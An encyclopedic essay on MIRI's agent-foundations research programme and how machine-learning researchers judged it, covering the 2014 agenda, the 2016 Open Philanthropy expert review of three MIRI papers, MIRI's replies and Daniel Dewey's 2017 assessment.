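# How machine-learning researchers received MIRI's agent-foundations research

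## MIRI, agent foundations and the researchers who judged them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that AI systems smarter than people would pose to humanity. From about 2013 to 2018, its researchers worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical programme that seeks theories of how an ideal agent should form beliefs and make decisions. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The researchers hoped these theories would help with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Nearly all AI now in use comes from machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most machine-learning researchers never commented on MIRI's programme, and many of those who looked at it doubted that it would make any AI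 system safer.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, nearly the opposite of the organisation's present aim. Within about three years Yudkowsky had come to believe that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. For the rest of the decade it worked more on persuasion than on mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which grew into the community blog LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

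In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It had also passed its teaching of rational thinking to a sister organisation, which left research as its only activity. When MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January 2013, it explained that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". So the institute was already worried about how it looked to scientists before it had published most of the work they would judge. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

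MIRI remained small. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that commissioned an expert review of MIRI's papers in 2016, put MIRI's budget at about $2 million a year and described the institute as outside mainstream academia.

### The 2014 agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out three challenges for the new research: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying goals that are actually good, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of the problems they thought people could work on immediately concerned reliability. They called that part of the agenda highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and it drew most of the criticism.

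Soares and Fallenstein's case for starting with theory rests on the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search program meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this trick. Soares and Fallenstein reasoned that a far more capable system would find far stranger shortcuts, so its designers would need to know exactly what problem it was meant to solve and exactly why it should succeed. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but people could already study the problem it would have to solve.

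MIRI wanted to describe an ideal solution for general intelligence, as Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's solution, described in 1950, was to lay out the tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program is approximating.

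One of Soares and Fallenstein's criteria for choosing problems was that they be "uncrowded", meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to settle them. They thought program verification was crucial, for instance, but left it out because an active community was already studying it. This was a sensible way for a small institute to spend its money, but it also meant that MIRI had deliberately picked problems on which few outsiders were expert, which mattered a good deal for what happened later.

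### The four problems of highly reliable agent design

Logical uncertainty, one of the HRAD topics, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. For example, the definition of pi fixes its 10^100th decimal digit, but nobody knows what that digit is. A sensible person would say the probability that it is 7 is one in ten. Classical probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assumes that every reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from what they know. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from that knowledge and probability 0 to everything that contradicts it, so the probability that the digit is 7 must be either 0 or 1.

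Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will land in. They wanted rules for assigning probabilities in such cases, and a good starting distribution for a reasoner to refine as it computes more. Both problems predate MIRI; the logicians Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman had studied probabilities on logical sentences in the 1950s and 1960s. Both were also hard. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive starting distribution in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. MIRI published its best-known answer, the logical induction algorithm, in 2016.

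The standard example in decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose that two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Causal reasoning holds the other prisoner's choice fixed, and confessing then saves a year whatever that choice is, so each should confess. But if both prisoners are the same deterministic program, they must choose the same way, and joint silence is better than joint confession. A theory that accounts for this link needs a way to determine what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give, and what would then happen to everything that resembles the program. Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy, and whether the term covers the same algorithm in another programming language or an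 opponent that matches the agent's choice 98% of the time. They had no formal answer and thought that nobody else did either.

World-modelling concerns how an agent can understand a world it is part of. Ray Solomonoff's classic 1964 account of ideal prediction describes a predictor that receives a stream of bits and considers every computer program that might be generating them, giving more weight to shorter programs. This predictor is outside its world, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world. The real system should therefore consider only worlds that contain it, but no one had worked out how to define that set. The agent's goals raise a related difficulty. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and the designers have defined diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system later models the world with quantum physics, which provides no ready list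 of atoms, it needs a way to identify diamonds in the new model.

The remaining topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and concerns how an agent can trust a successor cleverer than itself. The agent cannot check every action the successor would take, because if it could, the successor would not be cleverer. It has to rely on general reasoning, but formal logic limits what it can prove about the successor. Suppose a program rewrites itself only after proving, from some set of axioms, that the new version will behave well. The new version will also act on proofs from those axioms, so to approve it, the old version must show that whatever the axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, rules this out, because a consistent system of the relevant kind can prove "if A is provable, then A" only for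 statements A that it can prove anyway. In this toy setting, the program cannot approve even a successor exactly as strong as itself. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that the obstacle might look like an artefact of formal logic, but replied that much of it reappears in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

The agenda also covered corrigibility, meaning that a system does not resist correction or shutdown, and the learning of human values. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) regrouped the agenda's topics. Logical uncertainty and the problem of the agent inside its world became "embedded world-models", while corrigibility, value learning and Vingean reflection were grouped as "robust delegation". Decision theory kept its name, and MIRI added "subsystem alignment", the problem of stopping parts of a system from pursuing their own goals. MIRI's researchers called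 all of this work embedded agency.

### Why MIRI thought the work necessary

MIRI studied these idealised agents, which it did not expect anyone to run, because it believed that designers without a principled account of reasoning would have to build powerful AI by guesswork and would make serious mistakes. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this with an example from programming. He was commenting on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), an assessment by Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for AI risk. In the early 1970s, the designers of C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked trivial, but it has been a major source of security holes ever since. Soares feared similar early mistakes in AI, which would look minor and be very hard to undo.

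He was more moderate about the consequences than readers might expect from MIRI's reputation. He wrote that a seriously flawed design would most likely produce a system that simply does not work. He also denied that each problem in the agenda corresponded to a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle it, and it is better for the designers to understand how.

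Even if this would be good to understand, understanding it might not make AI systems safer, and MIRI's supporters gave different reasons for thinking it would. Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, separated four arguments that people on both sides had been mixing up.

The most modest argument for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research is incidental utility, the claim that it teaches us something relevant to safety, whether or not other research would teach us more. Wei Dai, an independent researcher who did early work on decision theory, has defended it on the grounds that it helps us understand how flawed decision procedures could go wrong. He has also raised the main objection, that the same insights might help people build powerful AI sooner, and he stopped working on decision theory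 partly for that reason.

MIRI calls its main argument "deconfusion." People were once deeply confused about infinity and electromagnetism before they came to understand them. MIRI argues that we are just as confused about agency now, and that trying to align an advanced AI in that state is like trying to reach the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics. On this view, the research need not produce a finished theory. Critics reply that experiments on machine-learning systems also clear up confusion. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has objected that a loose theory is too many steps removed from any real system to be useful.

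Precise specification is the more ambitious goal of developing a theory of rationality exact enough that someone could use it to build an advanced agent and understand what they had built. Paul Christiano, who worked with MIRI before he turned to machine-learning approaches to alignment, has suggested that good reasoning may be messy at every level, in which case no such theory exists. Dewey thought that even a correct theory might require too much computation to use in a practical system.

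The prediction argument is the boldest, since the theory would have to cover whatever AI systems people happen to build, including neural networks. Rice and Manheim write P(x) to mean that we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act. The precise specification argument needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while the prediction argument needs one that makes it true for all of them (∀x P(x)). They found no one at MIRI who had made the prediction argument, though the independent researcher John Wentworth has, and some critics wrote as if MIRI had.

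The complaint that HRAD results do not apply to neural networks therefore counts against some arguments for HRAD more than others. It directly undermines the argument from prediction, and it also weakens the argument from precise specification, because a theory of one well-understood design helps only if somebody builds that design. It mostly doesn't affect the argument from deconfusion, since its defenders never promised an application. But without an application, it is very hard for an outsider to tell whether deconfusion is happening.

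### How machine-learning researchers judge work

Machine-learning researchers usually judge an experimental result by its score on a benchmark, a fixed test that rival groups also run. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from about 26% to about 15%, and within a few years most of the field had changed its methods.

Theorists are expected to be concrete as well. They usually offer an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, with a finite-time guarantee. They might prove that after T rounds of prediction, a learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most c√T, for some constant c. The average excess per round is then at most c/√T, so running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound to a tenth. Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML send each paper to a few anonymous reviewers, who have a few weeks to read it and several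 others.

Agent foundations was a poor fit for the way machine-learning researchers usually judge work. No benchmark measured how well an agent copes with being part of its own world. MIRI describes its method as asking what would remain unsolved even if the problem were far simpler. One natural simplification is to give the agent unlimited computing time, which removes the constraint that makes algorithms interesting to most computer scientists. A theorem about such an agent may show that it eventually gets things right without showing how long that takes. MIRI also published much of the work itself. The agenda was a MIRI technical report, and for most of its open problems it refers readers to other MIRI reports. A conference reviewer new to the work had to understand an unfamiliar motive as well as the mathematics.

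One commenter under Dewey's post complained that HRAD had no way of learning from experiment, and promised more attention once a theory paper in AI safety proposed an experiment that could disprove it. A reply suggested looking at AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo has to estimate who is winning without working through all the continuations, which is logical uncertainty in practice, and perhaps HRAD could explain how such a program might fail. The suggestion is good, but it also shows the difficulty, because AlphaGo's designers had managed perfectly well without the theory.

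The same can be said of the decade that followed. In *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) observes that AI has come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is. This does not refute the agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein had warned that people might build superintelligence out of heuristics they did not understand, and claimed that no one could then align it. Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. But the success of deep learning removed any pressing reason for machine-learning researchers to take an interest in the agenda.

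### Who counts as mainstream, and what they left on record

"Mainstream" here means researchers with standing in machine learning or computer science outside MIRI. This excludes philosophers, although they were better placed than anyone to judge the decision theory. Some people are borderline cases, such as Christiano, who co-authored early MIRI work and later became a leading figure in machine-learning alignment.

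There is little evidence of what these researchers thought, because the great majority never commented in public. Most of what exists is commissioned reviews, forum posts and citations. Rice and Manheim concluded that no related academic discipline had embraced the work or fully evaluated it. The researchers' silence might mean that they read the papers and thought little of them, but it might also mean that they had never heard of MIRI. Those who did write at length were unusual in that most already took the risks of advanced AI seriously. They may also have shared a blind spot. Another commenter under Dewey's post pointed out that all four technical advisers whom Open Philanthropy consulted either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment.

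Readers can also easily mistake an opinion of MIRI for an opinion of its mathematics. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that the agent-foundations research would do much to reduce the risk from AI. In the same document, they credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and well, but complained that how it talked about the problem had put AI researchers off.

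## The 2016 expert review of MIRI papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it could find few people outside the institute qualified to judge its research. So it asked a group of experts to read individual papers closely. Their reviews are the most detailed record of what computer scientists thought of agent foundations.

### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

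MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reasoning about systems like oneself, so all five were HRAD work. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what additional staff would contribute. It also steered away from older work that Paul Christiano might have helped write, because he was one of its advisers.

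The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy also used four technical advisers: Christiano and the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) Two advisers and two external reviewers read each written paper, except for a paper on theorem provers, which had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone qualified to judge it.

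The fifth result, logical induction, received no external review. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who each wrote an assessment. The professors therefore never saw the result that MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers whether each paper was sound and new, how hard the results would be for someone else to obtain, and whether they helped explain how to reason well without being able to deduce everything. It asked only the technical advisers whether the work would make AI safer. The external reviews are therefore evidence about the mathematics, and most of the evidence about its relevance to AI risk comes from the advisers. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and at the end the staff and advisers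 met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. One adviser did not give permission to publish. The reviews of the remaining paper, Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft "Optimal Predictors", stayed private, though Open Philanthropy described them as very mixed.

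### The theorem-prover paper

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), the paper that did best, tackles the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which stops a program from approving a successor that relies on the same axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built a workaround in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They wanted HOL4 to be able to infer A from "A is provable".

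Löb's theorem rules out this step in general within a single system, so Fallenstein and Kumar added an axiom asserting that a certain enormous infinite set exists. Mathematicians call the size of such a set a large cardinal. With this axiom, they could construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and they showed how to ensure that a statement means the same thing inside the model as outside it. A proof that A is provable then yields a proof of A. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory in HOL would provide a model of HOL, and the new work derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

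The method can be repeated for a chain of programs in which each must approve its successor. Each generation requires one more large cardinal, because if n of them are enough to prove a statement inside the model, then n + 1 are enough to establish it outside. A program that starts with ten can go through ten rounds of replacement, and each version relies on slightly weaker axioms than the one that approved it.

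The external reviewer believed this was the first tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose proof checker. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the advanced logic and software skills to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and did not seem to have built the component such a program would need to check a written proof from within HOL.

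Both technical advisers respected the paper, and one thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. They were much less sure that it would make AI safer. One rated it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed, and the other rated it lower. Both doubted that future AI systems would run into this problem, because they did not expect those systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. The less enthusiastic adviser also suggested easier ways to avoid the problem, such as adding enough axioms for some large fixed number of generations, or letting a program improve only some of its parts.

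In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI had already tried improving a program in parts and had quickly found that it did not help. He thought a fixed number of generations would address only a symptom and would not resolve the underlying confusion about self-reference. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said MIRI used logic because mathematicians have no better tool for stating claims about what programs do.

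This paper had advantages the others lacked. Kumar worked at Cambridge University's Computer Laboratory and was a major contributor to HOL. A specialist conference had already accepted the paper, and it came with working code. A reviewer could judge it by the ordinary standards of theorem proving and admire it without accepting MIRI's reasons for writing it.

### Probabilities that come right in the limit

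*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) is about logical uncertainty. Probabilities on mathematical statements are usually expected to be coherent, which means that P(A) = 1 for every theorem A, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B provably cannot both be true. Like classical probability theory, this standard is too strict, because no program can be certain in advance of the output of every computation that finishes.

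A program can approach coherence, however. Mₙ(A) is the probability that a program M gives to A in its nth round of computation. Earlier work required only that these probabilities eventually converge to a coherent assignment. M can meet that requirement by giving A any probability until it finds a proof and then jumping to 1, which is useless to someone who wants an estimate before the computation finishes.

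Garrabrant and colleagues wanted M to use patterns before it could prove them. Suppose a slow computation f, given the number n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so M should assign them probabilities that add up to at most 1, long before anyone could run f(n). The main condition of inductive coherence concerns three sequences of statements that some program can list quickly (in time polynomial in n). If exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is provably true for each n, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) must approach 1. If every Aₙ is a theorem and every Bₙ and Cₙ is a plain contradiction, the probabilities of the contradictions must approach 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) must approach 1, even if the shortest proofs grow too fast for M to find them in time. The paper includes an algorithm that meets the standard.

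The two external reviewers found no mathematical errors but were not impressed. One could not see why these properties were the right ones. This reviewer thought that a theory of reasoning with limited computing power should either describe how real decision-makers estimate probabilities or help them do it better, and saw little use in the paper for either purpose. Another complaint was the running time, which is doubly exponential in n: 2^(2ⁿ) is about four billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10. A user who stops early also cannot tell how far the current probability is from its final value, and the reviewer suspected that no algorithm could work this out.

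A technical adviser explained why purely asymptotic guarantees might be of little use for safety. An inductively coherent program may assign certainty to a claim it has not proved, as long as it would correct the error given more time, which could be dangerous when it has to act now. A program that misses many patterns could still be safe if it assigns suitable uncertainty to its conclusions. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, an improved version of Q-learning, which is a standard way for programs to learn by trial and error. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and double Q-learning fixes this and performs better in modern systems. Soares also thought such research was valuable, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI.

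Soares defended the algorithm's running time by comparing it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run. By that comparison, a doubly exponential algorithm is an advance because it is at least computable. He conceded that the paper needed natural examples. His defence of the running time is reasonable for such abstract work, but most computer scientists become interested in an algorithm only when somebody might be able to run it. The reviewer who disliked the motivation wrote more bluntly that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and warned that this opinion rested partly on a careless look at two or three other MIRI papers. The same reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area.

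### Learning from results that arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) treats logical uncertainty as a forecasting problem. A learner predicts the results of longer and longer computations, and finds out each result only when the computation finishes. It can consult a set of "experts", which are rival prediction rules. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best-performing expert.

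Moderate delays in feedback do little harm. Quanrud and Khashabi proved in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that standard algorithms have regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With immediate feedback, each round counts as a delay of one, so D equals the number of rounds T and the bound is the usual √T. If every result takes ten rounds to arrive, D is 10T and the bound is only about three times as large, so average regret still falls towards zero.

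An external reviewer used an example with growing delays to argue that it is trivial to show that no learner can keep up with the best expert. In the example, result n arrives exp(n) steps late, so by time T the learner knows only about log T results, or 13 after a million steps and 20 after a billion. Even counting only the waiting up to time T, the delays add up to about T²/2. The square root of that total is proportional to T, so the bound on average regret no longer shrinks.

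The example would not work if the results were independent flips of the same biased coin. Even a few flips would be informative, and log T eventually becomes large, so the learner would find the right expert. A technical adviser tried a similar construction in working notes and found that average regret still vanished, though only as slowly as 1/log T. The paper's example instead uses batches of increasing size. A fair coin decides whether all the results in a batch are 0 or all are 1, and the learner sees none of them until the batch is over.

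Suppose the batches last 1, 10, 100, 1,000 rounds and so on, and the loss in each round is the square of the error. During a batch the learner has no information about the coin, so its best prediction is 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/4 each round. When a batch ends, it makes up at least 90% of all rounds so far. If the results were 1s, the expert that always predicts 1 has been right at least 90% of the time, and its average loss is at most 0.1. The learner's average regret is therefore at least 0.15 at the end of every batch.

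The other external reviewer was not convinced that this justified abandoning the usual measure of performance. Before the coins are tossed, an expert who always predicts 1 can expect to lose 1/2 per round, twice as much as one who always predicts 1/2. So a learner who predicts 1/2 can expect to do as well as any of these experts, and falls behind only an expert chosen in hindsight. This is a fair point about the definition of regret, but a learner still has to discover that it should predict 1/2, and on that problem MIRI had a better case than its reviewers recognised.

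The reviewer who had called the impossibility result trivial wondered why MIRI had not used the exponentially weighted average, a standard algorithm that gives an expert less weight the greater its past losses. Soares replied that it fails because of the batches. After a long batch of 1s, the expert who always predicts 1 has the smallest total loss, so the algorithm confidently predicts 1 throughout the next batch, even though that batch is equally likely to consist of 0s. MIRI's algorithm avoids this by testing experts only on sparse sets of rounds whose results are independent of one another. In the example, this means counting each coin once, so the expert who always predicts 1 gets no extra credit for a long batch of 1s.

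Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm's predictions converge to the best possible ones, but only if one of the experts the algorithm draws on already makes the best possible predictions. A technical adviser thought this condition assumed away most of the problem. It amounts to assuming that a rule that works on short computations will also work on long ones, and finding such a rule is a large part of what makes logical uncertainty hard. The paper gives only very weak bounds on how long convergence takes.

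The reviewer who had asked about the weighted average also found several gaps in a lemma that supports the main theorem, and concluded that the proof as written did not establish the result. One step took a bound on the chance that a random quantity reaches a fixed threshold and applied it to a random threshold, for which the bound may not hold. If the threshold is defined as the quantity's own value, for example, the quantity is certain to reach it. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, then published clarifications, and Soares admitted that the original had been "a bit lax". The same reviewer complained that MIRI had misdescribed one earlier paper on delays and missed Quanrud and Khashabi's.

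The two external reviewers disagreed about how difficult the work was. The reviewer who had objected to MIRI's measure of performance thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The one who had found the gaps thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument. Soares agreed with nearly all of the harsher review, and said in an online discussion later in 2016 that the proof had taken less than a week.

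### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. The comparison covers only the five results under review, which MIRI had chosen partly to showcase newer staff. It is still unflattering, because the four written papers alone had seven authors.

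The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI, although some thought it would help if anyone could do it. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work. His optimism made Open Philanthropy less sure of its own assessment.

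Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 instead. This was about as much as it expected to give its better academic grantees, though it stressed that it did not value MIRI's research alone that highly. It also wanted to reward MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, support a different way of thinking about AI safety, and compensate the staff for their time on the review. It hoped that the new machine-learning agenda MIRI had announced in May 2016 might go better. The grant is therefore a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of the mathematics.

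### What Soares had predicted

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict how reviewers would respond. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviews:

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, impressed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, both unimpressed |
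| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical, one dismissive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, unpublished |

Many of his predictions were right. He expected reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* correct and well written, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what it was for. He also foresaw complaints that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. He would have been quite surprised if anyone had called that result incorrect, so the gaps in the proof probably surprised him.

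His least accurate prediction was for the theorem-prover paper, which he gave only a 10% chance of a "good" review. He thought most reviewers would not understand it and a few would dismiss it because Gödel had supposedly shown the whole thing to be impossible. But the reviewer understood it well enough to explain it clearly and to notice a missing component that non-experts might overlook.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for the long conversations needed to understand the work. If MIRI was right about this, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the work's quality. But Soares's accurate forecasts do not help show that it was right, because someone who thought the work was weak would have made much the same forecasts. The theorem-prover review is more informative, since it shows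 that someone with the right background could recognise good work from the paper alone. However, it came from only one reviewer and concerned the most conventional paper in the set.

### MIRI's replies

Before anyone wrote the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a different reason to discount them. In an email that Soares later excerpted, he argued that progress in AI safety mostly takes the form of clearer concepts. His example was "utility indifference", a proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. It meant, roughly, designing an AI's goals so that it neither gains nor loses if someone switches it off. The proposal did not work, but Yudkowsky still thought it was an advance because it gave people a definite problem to solve, where before they had only joked about the danger of holding the off switch.

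Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have invented. When MIRI's proofs looked hard, he took that as a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, it matters little that the results in *Asymptotic Convergence* were easy to get, and the difficulty that reviewers admired in the theorem-prover paper is not much of a recommendation. He may well be right that important ideas often look obvious afterwards, but unimportant ones often do too, and his email did not explain how reviewers could tell the difference.

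Soares had a more specific complaint about the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, which he had counted as a single result. He agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone. One shows how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other shows how to learn from statistical patterns, such as the apparent equal frequency of the digits of pi. MIRI was surprised that the straightforward ways of achieving these two goals were incompatible, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. In the later online discussion, Soares said the impressive step was when Scott Garrabrant saw which two abilities to formalise and that they conflicted. He thought the reviewers had mostly assessed how hard it was to write the proofs after that step.

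The published reviews only partly support him. Open Philanthropy asked how hard the results would be to reproduce, and both external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* estimated the time in days or weeks. But they assessed MIRI's choice of problem as well as its proofs, and they criticised that choice. The reviewer who found the gaps in the proof argued that a learner facing several types of computation would need to know which type it was looking at, and that the setup left this information out. Soares replied that MIRI wanted a system that could face all computations at once, and that the algorithm could see which program had produced each result.

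MIRI was also unhappy that Open Philanthropy had left out a paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players who learn about one another from experience must start by giving some probability to the strategies that the others actually use. This is hard when the others are also learning, because each player must then consider opponents who reason as well as it does. Leike and colleagues constructed a large class of strategies that meets this requirement, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper. According to MIRI, it was the only submission written with academic publication and outreach in mind. Soares had given it at least a 40% chance of a "good" review, a much higher chance than he gave any paper in the table.

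Soares later explained that the grain-of-truth paper had not met Open Philanthropy's other criteria. He did not say which, but the paper built on a technique that Christiano had helped to develop, so the reason may have been to avoid a conflict of interest. He attributed the whole selection to an honest miscommunication, saying he had sent what MIRI considered its most important results without expecting outsiders to judge each paper by itself. Including the grain-of-truth paper would probably have made the external reviews more favorable, but it would have done less to change the advisers' minds, because they mainly doubted the agenda's relevance.

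One sceptic in the online discussion thought MIRI could hardly have been reviewed more fairly. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before, and Dewey had put in 100 hours. If even they were unconvinced, the sceptic argued, weak research was a better explanation than poor communication. Soares blamed his own explanations. When Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned halfway through the process, Soares realised that Dewey had understood something very different from what Soares thought he had conveyed.

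### Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates

Dewey published his assessment of HRAD in 2017. He estimated a chance of about 25% that its theories would apply to advanced AI systems. After accounting for how few AI researchers strongly supported the work, he estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if relatively little other alignment research took place. Once he allowed for other research, the figure fell to about 10%. He was fairly confident that a better approach was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He held these views tentatively and expected some of his reasoning to be mistaken.

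Dewey thought the lack of support was evidence against HRAD for two reasons. If HRAD were good basic science, a reasonable number of AI researchers should have recognised it as such, even if its style was unfamiliar. And if it applied to systems like today's, they should have found it much more interesting than they did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of them had looked at the work. A commenter who worked in machine learning replied that the field's response was not very informative, because people were not paying attention to MIRI's work. This seems right about the field as a whole, since people cannot have rejected papers they never read. The evidence therefore comes from the reactions of the dozen or so people who took part in the review and the researchers Dewey had spoken to.

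Even a correct version of the argument should not change anyone's estimate very much. Suppose HRAD has a 25% chance of being promising, and an unpromising programme would lack advocates 90% of the time. If a promising programme would lack them 50% of the time, their absence lowers the chance to about 16%. If a promising programme would lack them 80% of the time, because hardly anyone had read the work, the chance falls only to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but Dewey's own estimate fell by a similarly small amount, from about 25% to about 20%, and his confidence in other research made more difference.

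Dewey thought social barriers and poor communication partly explained the lack of interest, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote about its work in an unusual way. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and some had praised the theorem-prover paper. If MIRI's manner had put them off, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews. He also noted that researchers had shown much more interest in other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility. He was only moderately confident about the external reviewers, whom he had not dealt with much. He was surer of the technical advisers, who took alignment seriously and had talked with him at length, and he said their opinion was probably his most important evidence.

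Dewey's case is strong on the mathematics. The reviewers restated the theorems correctly and read closely enough to find gaps in a lemma. His case is weaker on why the theorems might matter. One adviser had to speculate about MIRI's reasons for studying logical uncertainty, and added an important one only after talking to the other reviewers. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* found no explanation of how it related to AI risk, and thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. Poor communication is therefore a bad explanation of why reviewers found the proofs easy, but it could plausibly explain some of their doubts about relevance, which mattered more to Dewey's conclusion.

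The advisers' agreement is also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because they discussed the work together before Open Philanthropy reached its verdict, and their shared leaning towards machine learning may have given them the same blind spots. Dewey knew that experts can overlook good work, because he considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance even though few philosophers had taken it up.

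He still wanted some HRAD work to continue. He thought a 10% chance that it would help significantly was reason enough, especially since few other funders were likely to pay for it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing whether its theories would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to find the work and begin to advocate for it.

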